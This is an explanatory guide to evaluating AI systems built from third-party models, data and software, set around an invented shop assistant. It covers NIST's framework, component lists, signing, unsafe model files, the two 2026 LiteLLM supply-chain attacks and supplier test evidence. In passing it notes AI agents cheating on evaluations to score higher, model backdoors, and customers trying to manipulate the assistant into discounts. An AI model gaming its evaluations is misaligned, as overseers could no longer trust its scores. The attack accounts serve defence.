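# Evaluating AI systems built from third-party data, models and software, before and after release

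## Why supplier test results and laboratory tests are not enough

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence rent a model from one company, take free software from another, buy or collect data, and combine these into a system that does a particular job. Evaluating the system means finding out whether it does that job well and safely enough for the people who will depend on it, and whether it continues to do so. But those responsible for the system did not make most of its parts and often cannot inspect them.

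For example, an online shop that sells kitchen appliances might want an assistant on its website to handle questions about deliveries, returns and faults. The shop and its figures are invented, but the design is ordinary.

| Component | What it does | Who makes or runs it | What the shop can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Writes the replies | An AI company, on its own computers | The text that goes in and the text that comes out |
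| Retrieval database | Finds passages relevant to a question | A software company; the documents come from the shop and from appliance makers | The documents and the search results |
| Open-source gateway | Passes messages between the website and the other parts, and keeps logs | Volunteer programmers who publish the code | All of the code, including other packages it relies on |
| Purchased safety filter | Scores messages and replies, and blocks some | A security company | The score and the verdict |

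Suppose a customer asks whether she can return a kettle she has used. The gateway sends her message to the filter. If the filter lets it through, the gateway searches the database for the passages closest in meaning to the question, perhaps a paragraph of the returns policy and a page of the kettle's manual. It combines these with the question and the shop's standing instructions, sends the whole text to the model, passes the reply through the filter, and shows the customer the result.

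The model, the gateway, the filter, the database software and the appliance makers' manuals are all third-party components. A third-party component is any dataset, model, software package, hosted service or tool that another organisation, the supplier, made or runs. The shop is the deployer, which means it puts the finished system into use and answers for its results. Before launch, the shop tries the assistant in a test environment, a controlled setting where staff choose the questions and play the customers. After launch, the assistant is in operation, with real customers and orders, Saturday traffic, and surrounding software that may change from week to week.

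### How the model reaches the shop

The shop knows least about the model. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes text and gives a probability for each possible next fragment of text. In training, the supplier runs huge quantities of text through the function and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that the fragments that actually came next get higher probabilities. Most of what the model can do, and much of what it gets wrong, is encoded in those weights, and nobody can identify it just by looking at them.

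Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples or ratings. It adjusts the model's weights to encourage certain behaviour, such as answering politely or refusing dangerous requests. The supplier usually does some fine-tuning before release, and a deployer or a firm in between may do more. Each round produces a different model, so earlier test results may not apply to it.

Hosting a model means keeping its weights on one's own computers and running them there for other people. The shop's supplier hosts the model, so the shop never holds the weights, and the supplier can replace them or change the software around them without the shop doing anything. Some other suppliers publish their weights for download, and a deployer that hosts such a model itself can keep the file fixed.

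The shop's gateway calls the hosted model through an API (application programming interface), a published format for the requests that one program sends to another. Each call includes the name of a model, the text and a few settings, such as the maximum reply length and the amount of randomness. The supplier decides which weights to run when a call gives that name.

### The measurement problems in NIST's framework

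The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, released version 1.0 of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. One chapter, *Framing Risk* (2023), lists the reasons why the risk of an AI system is hard to measure. It defines risk as the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences. For the shop, this means how often the assistant misstates the returns policy and how much each misstatement costs. A supplier's test report is unlikely to contain either figure.

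The first item on the list is third-party software, hardware and data, where NIST warns that the supplier's risk metrics may not align with the deployer's. This can happen even when everyone is honest. Suppose the safety filter's supplier reports that it catches 98 per cent of harmful messages and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless ones. The shop receives 20,000 messages a day, of which 100 are harmful. The filter blocks 98 of the harmful messages and 199 of the 19,900 harmless ones, so about two in every three blocked messages come from ordinary customers. The supplier's percentages are correct, but the shop cares about customers who leave without an answer. That result depends on the share of harmful messages in the shop's own traffic, which the supplier has never seen.

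The problem is worse if the supplier does not say how it arrived at 98 per cent, because the shop cannot tell whether the test messages were all in English or whether the filter had been trained on the same attacks. Nor can the shop confidently recalculate the figure for its own conditions. The way the shop uses the filter can also cause problems, and NIST counts how customers use and integrate third-party parts as a source of risk in itself. For example, a filter that the supplier tested on whole conversations may do poorly behind a gateway that forwards only the latest message.

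The shop cannot yet count on every supplier using the same standard test, because such tests are still being developed. In 2023 NIST recorded a lack of consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness, and added that people can oversimplify measures, game them or come to rely on them in unexpected ways. NIST's companion roadmap for the framework lists standardised evaluation methods, which were still missing, among its top priorities. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) reported that it had released an outline of a testing standard for comment, with the full draft still to come. Market Realist's *AI Is Becoming a Bank Risk-Control Problem, Not Just a Tech Experiment* reports that NIST later sought comments until 6 October on a draft framework for testing AI systems.

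Test results can now be gamed even when the supplier is honest. The March briefing also mentions research by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation on AI agents (models that act through software tools) that try to cheat on standardised evaluations to score higher. GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* reports that Stevie Bergman, who heads applied systems at the centre, said at a 2026 trade event that "we need to figure out how to equip" those who adopt and deploy AI, as the shop does, to judge which system suits their use.

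Risk also changes over a system's life cycle, from design to retirement. Early measurements may differ from later ones, and some risks are hidden at first and grow as the system changes. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) notes that training data can also change, sometimes unexpectedly, with effects on the system that are hard to understand. NIST also points out that the developer and the deployer of a pre-trained model see different risks, and that the deployer may not realise its own use brings risks the developer never considered. The developer of the shop's model may have tested hard for help with weapons or malicious code, but those tests would hardly pick up a confidently wrong returns deadline, which may be the assistant's most expensive mistake for the shop. Nobody in the AI supply chain, meaning all the organisations and components on which the system directly or indirectly depends,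 is well placed to catch this alone. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter on what organisations should do, observes that those in charge of one part often lack full visibility or control over the others.

Laboratory measurements can be informative before release, but NIST cautions that they may differ from the risks that emerge in operation. The shop's staff write in full sentences, ask one thing at a time and know the product range. Its customers misspell words, paste in entire emails, and ask about a late parcel and a refund in the same message. Laboratory tests deal worst with the few customers who will try to talk the assistant into a discount. NIST stated in the March briefing that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models withstand attackers who adapt. NIST's centre built a program that generates new attacks by trial and selection, because testing against a fixed list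 of attacks mostly measures resistance to that list.

The chapter lists other measurement problems that also apply to the assistant. Some risks emerge only in use, so nobody has a metric ready for them. Opaque systems are hard to measure, and the shop will often see that a reply was wrong but be unable to find out why. The shop also needs a human baseline, because the assistant takes over work from people. If the assistant gets 4 per cent of returns questions wrong, the shop needs to know how often its telephone staff get them wrong, which it may never have counted. NIST says that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

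NIST asks organisations to test AI systems before deployment and regularly in operation. They should demonstrate performance under conditions similar to those of deployment, document how far the results generalise, and record the risks they will not or cannot measure. They should also map the risks of every component, including third-party ones, and have a plan for when a high-risk one fails. NIST specifies these outcomes but leaves users to choose the methods and decide how much risk is tolerable.

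### How far the revision has got

NIST is revising the framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The list of measurement problems doesn't name any of those subjects, so it may well survive the revision. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations urged the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, to keep the framework's core structure while it prepares "targeted modifications" (*ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

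A month later, NIST still listed the revised framework as future work. Its main page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, announces the revision but offers only version 1.0 for download, with no draft of a successor. NIST's broader topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still used the framework's old name after an update on 30 September 2026. (The topic page's title follows an executive order that tells US agencies to write "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.) For lawyers advising companies, Mondaq's *Forest First* concludes that version 1.0 is still sound to build on, provided that the organisation expects it to change. That seems right at least for the measurement problems, which arise from how these systems are built and would exist without the framework.

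### Three questions that people confuse

When the shop's manager asks whether the assistant has "passed its tests", she may be asking any of these:

- Is each component what its supplier says it is?
- Does it work, and fail acceptably, in this use?
- Will that stay true?

The evidence for one is poor evidence for the others, and the assistant can pass on any of them while failing on the next.

Testing an assistant's replies may not show whether its components are authentic, meaning that they are what they appear to be. For example, an attacker takes over the account of a programmer who maintains the gateway and publishes an altered version, which the shop installs. The altered gateway forwards every message correctly, the replies are as good as before, and the assistant answers all two hundred of the shop's test questions correctly. But the gateway also copies each customer's name and address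 to a computer abroad. More test questions would not reveal this, but comparing the installed file with the one the maintainers released might.

Suppose every component is genuine and the correct version, but the database still holds last year's returns policy beside the new one. The model receives the old policy and tells a customer that she has sixty days to return the kettle, when she has thirty, even though no one has attacked the system. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes the same distinction in NIST's plans for handling AI incidents, which recognize that a technically secure system can still do harm through incorrect outputs or unsafe decisions. The words "fail acceptably" matter because no assistant will be right every time. The shop can accept an assistant that admits it cannot find the answer and passes the customer to a member of staff, but not one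 that gives her the wrong deadline. A test that counts both as "not answered correctly" hides this difference.

Finally, suppose the shop gets both of these right in March. The components are authentic, the old policy is gone, and the assistant does well on questions drawn from real customer emails. In June, the supplier replaces the model's weights without changing its name, and the assistant, which used to state only the policy, starts adding guesses meant to be helpful. Or the supplier changes nothing, but a manufacturer recalls a toaster, and half the week's questions are about the recall, a subject the shop never tested. In either case, the March results, though accurate at the time, don't show how well the assistant answers customers in June.

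It is unclear who should notice or repair each of these failures. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, who stressed the need for clear responsibilities across vendors, according to MeriTalk. NIST's notice of the resulting report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists clarifying responsibilities across model developers, deployers and users as future work. Until someone does that work, the shop has to agree with each supplier in advance who tells whom about a change and who can switch the assistant off.

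### The order of the work

The checks depend on one another in ways that suggest an order, though NIST prescribes no strict sequence for its framework. The deployer first lists the components, with their versions and origins, and checks that they are authentic, because testing the wrong file is wasted effort. It then reads the suppliers' evidence, in light of the applicable standards and legal duties, to see which of its own questions remain open. Next it tests the data and the model separately, because faults are easier to trace that way, and sets up a check that a hosted model is still the one it tested. It then tests the assembled system, because parts that work separately can fail together. Before full release, it works out how operation will differ from the test environment and estimates performance under real conditions, at first with little or no effect on customers. Once the system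 is in general use, the deployer keeps measuring it. NIST's report AI 800-4 covers this post-deployment monitoring. The deployer returns to an earlier step whenever a component, the customers or the use changes.

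## Listing the components and checking that they are authentic

The deployer begins with an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the system's models, datasets, software and services, with their versions and origins. The list is most useful when someone announces a fault in one of these components. On 11 May 2026 the security firm Aikido found that attackers had published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including the one that the AI company Mistral supplies for calling its models. LiteLLM (2026) told users of its free gateway, which does the same job as the shop's, that they did not need to worry because the gateway contacts Mistral directly and never installs the package. A shop with no list would have had to search its servers during the attack to find out whether it had installed any of the affected packages.

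### What goes on the list

Sheh and Geappen divide an AI supply chain into data, models, programs and infrastructure, and assign roles to each (*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, 2025). All four have hosts and users. Data and models also have creators, and programs and infrastructure have developers and integrators. Data have aggregators as well, who decide which items belong in a collection but don't necessarily store them.

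When the list records who fills each role, a deployer without much AI expertise knows whom to ask about a risk. Recording the roles also reveals risks that would be missed with a single "supplier" column. For example, if an aggregator publishes a dataset as a list of web addresses, the hosts of those pages can change them at any time and may not know that anyone trains on them. The dataset's contents can then change while its name and version number stay the same.

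Sheh and Geappen treat any information that contributes to the output as data. Besides training data, this includes the documents a system retrieves, the web pages it opens and the text a user pastes in for reference, but not the user's instruction itself. So the shop lists its returns policy and the appliance manuals. It can't list customers' pasted emails in advance, but it can record that the assistant accepts them.

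The shop's manager expects the list to have four entries, one for each component she bought or chose. Her programmer finds more, including a second model that nobody had planned for. The retrieval database needs an embedding model, which converts text into numbers so that the software can find passages with similar meanings. The first time it starts, the database software downloads one from Hugging Face, a public site with more than two million models. The list below uses invented details. A hash is a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, a commit is a saved state of a project's files, and an image is a program packaged with everything it needs to run.

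| Component | Kind | What the shop records | What it cannot find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Model, infrastructure | Supplier, dated model name, settings | The weights, the training data, the supplier's own suppliers |
| Safety filter | Model, program | Supplier, product version, score at which it blocks | The underlying model and its training data |
| Gateway | Program | Version 4.2.1, image hash, source repository and commit | How carefully the maintainers reviewed each change |
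| 143 packages inside the gateway | Program | Name, version and hash of each | Everything they may fetch once running |
| Retrieval database | Program | Version, image hash | The source code |
| Embedding model | Model | Repository, commit, file format, file hashes | Most of the training data |
| Returns policy | Data | Owner, date in force, file hash | Nothing important |
| Appliance manuals | Data | Manufacturer, edition, date received, file hash | Whether a newer edition exists |
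| Standing instructions | Data | Author, version | Nothing important |
| Rented server | Infrastructure | Company, region, operating-system image | The hardware and staff behind it |

The shop can take its questions for each supplier from the last column. The list also needs a date, because updates can add components. Sheh and Geappen give the example of a tablet for patient records, where an update adds an AI predictive keyboard and the clinician doesn't notice.

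### Formats and minimum contents

Most tools write such lists in one of two formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation or CycloneDX from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. Both began with ordinary software and have since added fields for a model's training data, provenance, licence and integrity. Sheh and Geappen point out that neither format is mainly concerned with performance and intended use, which a supplier describes in a model card. They compare the model card to the nutrition label on a food packet, and the bill of materials to the list of ingredients.

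SPDX grew out of work on software licences, and its version 3 can express relationships such as which dataset a developer used to train a model. CycloneDX grew out of security work and has a separate section for hosted services, which suits the shop's rented model and filter. For the shop, that section and the format its suppliers already use probably matter more than the finer differences. Neither format ensures that the entries are accurate.

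Governments have set minimum contents for component lists of ordinary software. The US Commerce Department's 2021 baseline covers the supplier, the component's name, version and other identifiers, its dependencies, and who wrote the list and when. A draft revision that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued in August 2025 added the component's hash, its licence, the tool that produced the list and the stage at which it did so. These fields describe the gateway well but the hosted model poorly, because the shop has no model file to hash.

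Work on AI-specific lists had not closed that gap when Sheh and Geappen surveyed it in 2025. A community group under CISA was adapting existing formats, focusing on the model and its training data rather than the implementation around them. A British project, TAIBOM, aimed to cover the whole chain from training data to results, but so far described only a single neural network.

### Indirect dependencies and what arrives later

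The shop chose one gateway, the gateway's maintainers chose about thirty packages, and the maintainers of those packages chose the rest. A programmer can find all 143 packages in a lockfile, where the installer records every package it selected, direct or indirect, with exact versions and usually hashes. Listing the contents of the finished image is safer still, because the image also contains operating-system software that no Python lockfile covers.

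Tracing a model's ancestry is harder. Uploaders to Hugging Face can name the model they started from, and a deployer can follow these declarations back through earlier models. If an uploader declares nothing, the deployer can trace no further, even if the model was built from another one. For a hosted model, the deployer can only ask the supplier, and perhaps require in the contract that the supplier keep a list of the model's components and give notice of changes.

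Even a complete list shows only what the system contained when the list was made. The database may reload manuals overnight. An AI agent may choose tools from a server that adds new ones each week, and a program that requests a model by name may receive different files next month. The shop can reduce this uncertainty by copying the embedding model into its own storage and loading it only from there. It can also block the gateway's server from contacting anything except the database, the filter and the hosted model, and log the hash of every file the system fetches.

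### What each check establishes

Pinning a component means naming the exact version the installer must fetch, instead of accepting the newest. A pinned gateway stays the same until someone at the shop changes the version number, but that version may have been unsafe from the start. The name must also be one that nobody can reuse for a different version. On Docker Hub, a public store of images, the publisher moves the label "latest" from one image to the next, so pinning to it doesn't keep the image the same. For models, *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's documentation recommends pinning to a particular commit.

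A file hash identifies a file by its contents instead of its name. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a file into a 256-bit number, written as 64 digits and letters. Changing even one comma in the file produces a different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the hash of the installed gateway matches the one on the shop's list, the shop is running the file it listed, though that file may already have been malicious when it was listed. If the shop copied the hash from the download page, an attacker who could replace the file there could probably replace the hash too.

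A digital signature shows that someone with a particular private key signed the file. Anyone can verify this with the matching public key, so the shop can check a new release whose hash it has never seen. The shop must first obtain the right public key. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) recommends taking it from a specific commit, which nobody can alter, rather than from a release label, which only the project's protection rules prevent people from changing. Even with the right key, the shop can't tell whether the file was signed by the maintainer or by a thief who has the private key or controls the machine that uses it.

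Model signing applies the same idea to a folder of files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a method that hashes every file in a model and signs the set of hashes. Covering the whole folder matters because, as Nguyen and colleagues note, a malicious configuration file can run code during loading even if the weights are unchanged. The signature doesn't show how the developer trained the model or whether the weights contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

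Hashes and signatures can match even when a model comes from the wrong organisation. In May 2026 someone put up a Hugging Face repository that imitated an OpenAI release. If a deployer had found it through a search and recorded its hashes, later checks would have confirmed only that the deployer still had the impostor's files. It is safer to follow the link from the developer's own website and copy the full repository name from there.

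A provenance attestation is a signed record of how, where and from what source a file was built. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an OpenSSF framework, grades these records. Its first build level requires a record to exist, and the second requires a hosted build service to produce and sign it. The third also requires the service to isolate each build and keep the signing key out of reach of the project's own build steps, which makes the record much harder to forge. An authentic record can still show that a file came from an unexpected source, so the shop has to decide in advance which repository and build process it will accept, and have software reject anything else.

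Malware scanners look for known harmful code or suspicious operations. A hit is a good reason to stop, but a clean result doesn't prove that a component is safe. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which attackers' code evaded a widely used scanner for model files. The scanner is also a third-party component, often with access to passwords, so it belongs on the list of components.

The file format of downloaded weights determines whether opening the file can run code. Python's pickle format stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and an attacker can add their own. Safetensors stores only the numbers and a description of their layout, so loading the file runs no code from it. However, some libraries have a setting called `trust_remote_code`, which allows a program to run Python code from the model's repository whatever format the weights are in.

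### How flagged models spread

Hugging Face displays scanners' warnings on the pages of flagged models. Nguyen and colleagues studied whether programmers use these models anyway. They took 16,977 models that Protect AI, a security company whose scanner is integrated with Hugging Face, had flagged by January 2026. For a deployer, the main danger here is code that runs when a program loads the model, although the flags also cover backdoors and unsafe operations during use.

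The researchers then searched GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, for each model's exact name. They also looked for software packages from the matching repositories, models fine-tuned from the flagged ones, and Spaces, which are applications that run on Hugging Face.

| Where the models appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Source code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
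| Repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Fine-tuned descendants | 136 (0.8%) | 419 descendants |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One model that judges whether a text is positive or negative shows how risk spreads from one model to others. It had more than 655,000 downloads, and its name appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 applications. Other people had fine-tuned 24 models from it. Only four of these used Safetensors, while the others kept the older format that can run code, and most had not been scanned. Someone who looked only at a fine-tuned model's page would probably see no warning.

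To learn how programmers load such models, the researchers took 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 repositories. They converted each file into a graph of how values pass through the program, marked the flagged model's name, and searched for recurring patterns around it. Sometimes the name went straight into a loading function. In other cases it first passed through a variable or another function, or the program checked a condition, such as whether a copy was already on the disk, to decide whether to load the model. None of the patterns contained a hash check or any other check of the model's origin.

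The figure of 21,313 references overstates the practical danger. A model's name in source code doesn't prove that the program ever loads the model, and the most frequently referenced model is one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. The flags come from automated scanners, which can be wrong. But the search also missed private code and names that programs assemble while running.

A narrower count is more worrying. Of 554 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to its flaw, 553 met the conditions for the flaw to matter. Of these, 533 involved formats that can run code on loading. The loading functions had no safeguard in 272 cases, and the code left out or disabled an available one in the other 261. The count may be somewhat high for up-to-date systems because it includes code that calls PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, without specifying its protective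 setting. PyTorch has applied that setting by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. The researchers also didn't run the programs or show that anyone had exploited them.

The shop can conclude little from a warning on the model's page, or from the absence of one, so the programmer also has to read the loading code. She checks that the database fetches a fixed commit of the embedding model, accepts only Safetensors files and leaves `trust_remote_code` off.

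### The two malicious LiteLLM releases

Attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM's official distribution channels twice in 2026, by different routes. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security firm Socket puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week. Both times the malware stole passwords and access keys, which gateways like LiteLLM tend to hold in large numbers.

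On 24 March, compromised versions of LiteLLM (1.82.7 and 1.82.8) appeared on PyPI, the public index from which most people install Python packages. They were available from 10:39 UTC for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The company behind LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in its build process that attackers had compromised. The attackers used stolen credentials to upload the packages directly to PyPI, bypassing the build process. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that researchers at Endor Labs found code in the packages that was not in the project's source repository. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) notes that GitHub had no matching release either. The attack was discovered when the package crashed inside a code editor.

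The attack exposed people who installed the package without pinning a version, or whose other software installed it as an unpinned dependency. The company asked anyone who had installed or upgraded the package up to 16:00 UTC to check whether they were affected, since PyPI had deleted the compromised versions by then. It did not affect people who used the official Docker image or LiteLLM's cloud service, installed the code from the source repository, or stayed on earlier versions. Although the exposure was short, in August the security company Hudson Rock linked an archive of data stolen in the attack to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security.

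After March the company tightened its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists signed images, a private release repository, and publishing restricted to an account tied to one office laptop. On 21 October the release process nevertheless built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. It was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. On Docker Hub, the version's own label and the general labels "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" pointed to the malicious image from 11:46 to 14:20. This time users who fetched the official image during those hours were exposed, but customers of the company's private enterprise registry were not. All earlier versions remained safe.

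In its first updates, the company suggested that the attacker had found access tokens in the logs of an internal system, perhaps through a recently patched flaw. It later marked those updates as partly wrong and published a final account on 23 October. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), that account starts on 27 May, when someone put a file containing a master key into a public repository. Staff soon noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.

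On 10 October the attacker used the key to get a token with the GitHub organisation owner's full rights, and then took two engineers' tokens. Eleven days later the attacker pointed the release process at a repository called Berri-AI/litellm, while the genuine one is BerriAI/litellm, without the hyphen. The office-laptop rule might have stopped the release, but the company had relaxed it that week so that two engineers could get bug fixes out faster. The attacker used one token to start the release and another to approve it.

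The two cases give different verdicts on the same checks:

| Check by the deployer | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staying pinned to an earlier version and its hash | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Using the official image instead of the PyPI package | Avoids it | No protection |
| Verifying the image signature | No protection for PyPI users | The malicious image passes |
| Comparing the package's files with the published source | Detects it | Detects it |
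| Requiring provenance from the exact source repository | Detects it, if genuine releases carry such records | Detects it, if the record names the lookalike |
| Waiting several days before upgrading | Avoids it | Avoids it |

Checking provenance would probably have been the most direct automatic way to catch the malware in October. Help Net Security reports that the image's build records named the hyphenated repository as its source. Software that compared the whole name could therefore have rejected the image, though a person glancing at the records might easily have missed the hyphen. With the owner's rights, the attacker could perhaps have put the malware into the genuine repository instead, and the provenance would then have looked normal.

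Comparing the package with its source would have revealed the tampering because the official source code for version 1.107.0 was clean. The attacker had changed only the installation package, adding three files that Python reads at startup, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). Such files stand out even when a package contains compiled parts that are hard to compare with source code. They ran whenever Python started, whether or not the application used LiteLLM, so starting Python to check a suspect installation would have run the malware again. This is a good reason to keep the bill of materials off the server it describes.

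In November LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with keyless signing, in which a short-lived certificate ties each signature to the account or build process that made it. This leaves no long-lived key to steal. Keyless signing alone would not have stopped the October release, because the attacker used the project's own build process.

Waiting before installing a new version is the easiest protection against both attacks. TecnoAndroid reports that several security firms spotted the October release within six minutes, and that PyPI quarantined the packages within two hours both times. A company that waits seven days to install new gateway versions would have avoided both attacks. It would also have received any fixes in those versions a week late, which is dangerous when attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability being fixed.

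So the shop might keep the seven-day wait as its normal rule but let a named programmer make exceptions for urgent security fixes. She would first compare the package with its source and check its provenance, then install it by hash and update the list. The new version would still have to go through the shop's own tests, because a genuine release can be faulty. In July, for example, LiteLLM's users found that an update had silently broken caching.

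## Reading a supplier's evidence when there is no common standard

Once the shop knows that its components are authentic, it can read what their suppliers have written about them. Most model suppliers publish a model card. A large hosted model often has a longer system card too, which covers the model and the safeguards and tools that the supplier runs around it. Sellers of finished products, such as the shop's safety filter, are more likely to send a private test report, sometimes from a laboratory they paid. No common standard sets out what these documents must contain, so two suppliers can both claim to stop 99 per cent of attacks and mean very different things.

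Suppose the system card for the shop's model reports that 1 per cent of attempts to make the model ignore its instructions succeeded. This matters to the manager because some customers will try to talk the assistant into a discount.

### Questions for the supplier, in order

It is best to check the model's version first, because a mismatch can make the other questions pointless. If the card describes the February model and the shop uses the one dated April, the 1 per cent figure is for a different model. Even when the names match, the models may differ, because suppliers sometimes serve a quantized copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory and can behave slightly differently. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores AI companies on what they disclose, and one of its 100 criteria is whether a company reports the quantization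 of the model it serves.

A supplier's test results also depend on the harness, the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and retries, and on any safeguards that were switched on. If the supplier tested with its own input filter running and the shop's API calls bypass that filter, the shop is buying a weaker product than the card describes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a joint network run by nine countries and the EU, gives guidance on prompts in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance accepts prompts tuned to each model when the aim is to find the best it can do, but recommends prompts and tasks close to real use when the aim is to predict usefulness in a customer-facing application. The shop should therefore treat a score from tuned prompts as closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

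The manager can then ask what the test involved. The network advises evaluators to record whether a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) measures the quality of interest directly or only something related. For example, attempts to extract weapons instructions are only loosely related to attempts to extract a discount. The model's training data may also have included the test, which would make the score too high. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with its tests.

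It matters who ran the test because a supplier can choose which results to publish, and a laboratory it pays may need permission to publish bad ones. Who ran the test also affects the grading, which another language model often does. The network calls for checking automated grades against human judgements on a representative sample. Without that check, a grader might count "I can't normally do this, but here is 10 per cent off" as a refusal.

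The card should also give the number of attempts, because 1 per cent could mean one success in 100 or ten in 1,000. If the attempts were independent, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.03 to 5.4 per cent with 100 attempts, and from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent with 1,000. The interval accounts only for chance, so the result can still mislead if the test was badly chosen. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* covers more elaborate methods, which, according to Executive Gov, can measure uncertainty more precisely than simple averages if the evaluator specifies the statistical model correctly.

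Last, the manager looks for what the evidence leaves out, such as other languages, long conversations, or how bad the failures were. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on a study of 14 models across more than 500 benchmark runs. One benchmark had the models play customer-service agents, and the most common violation across all of them was a wrong charge or refund. The researchers found this by reading the full transcripts, because the final accuracy scores did not show it. For a shop, the omission of such errors could matter more than anything in the card.

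### From one attempt to a hundred

Even if the answers are good, the supplier's figure measures only the share of single attempts that succeed. The shop's manager wants to know how likely a customer who keeps trying is to get his discount eventually.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.01, a customer who makes 100 attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, of succeeding at least once. The probability is about 10 per cent for 10 attempts and 95 per cent for 300.

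The same calculation magnifies the uncertainty in the supplier's figure. If the 1 per cent came from ten successes in 1,000 attempts, the customer's chance could plausibly lie between 38 and 84 per cent. If it came from one success in 100, the range is 2.5 to 99.6 per cent, which is too wide to be of much use.

Independence here means that every attempt has the same 1 per cent chance, whatever the customer asks and whatever happened before. This is rarely true. The table shows how much the result can vary even when the supplier has honestly measured 1 per cent in every case.

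| What lies behind the 1% | What the customer does | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| One request in 100 always works and the others never do | Picks a request at random and repeats it 100 times | 1% |
| One request in ten works a tenth of the time and the others never do | Picks a request at random and repeats it 100 times | 10% |
| Every attempt has the same independent chance | Makes any 100 attempts | 63% |
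| The supplier used a fixed list of attacks | Learns from refusals, and from the 51st attempt succeeds 3% of the time | 87% |
| One request in 100 always works and the others never do | Tries all 100 requests once | 100% |

If the model's weaknesses are tied to particular requests, the figure is below 63 per cent for an attacker who keeps repeating one request and above it for one who varies his requests. This is because repeating a request that the model always refuses never works. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts can also exceed 63 per cent, and NIST's March briefing warned about this kind of attacker.

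To tell these cases apart, the shop needs the results for each request over several runs. The Princeton researchers ran every task five times for this reason. Two models can have the same average even though one fails on the same few tasks every time and the other fails on different tasks in each run. A developer can find and repair the weak spots only in the first model.

The manager should also ask what the supplier counted as an attempt. If an attempt was a whole conversation of twenty messages, the 1 per cent already accounts for some persistence. She also has some control over *n*. If the gateway passes a customer to a member of staff after five refused requests, the figure for independent attempts falls to about 5 per cent, though the customer could try again by opening another account.

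### Which standards exist

A supplier may answer such questions with a certificate, but its usefulness depends on what the standard examines. A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its affairs, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and whether it audits itself. A supplier can meet that standard and still sell a filter that does badly on the shop's messages. A measurement standard covers how to produce a test result that other people can interpret and repeat.

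ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the main management-system standard for AI. An outside auditor can certify that a company has the required policies, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and reviews. The standard sets no error rate for any model. For the shop, a certificate is moderately good evidence that someone at the supplier will handle a complaint, but almost no evidence about the 1 per cent figure.

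The closest thing to a measurement standard for language models is NIST's AI 800-2, which is still a draft. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft is voluntary, and NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff who run tests, including those at deployers, but expects buyers to benefit too. It covers defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that it calls for confidence intervals or standard errors and for claims no broader than the test supports. She adds that NIST considers benchmarks best suited to structured, verifiable and stable tasks. They are therefore better for checking whether the assistant states the right returns deadline than for measuring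 customer satisfaction.

The international network based its July guidance on the NIST draft and wrote it for outside evaluators. The guidance doesn't cover adversarial testing, agents or the interpretation of results. A supplier could follow it carefully and still publish nothing about how its system responds to customers who push for discounts.

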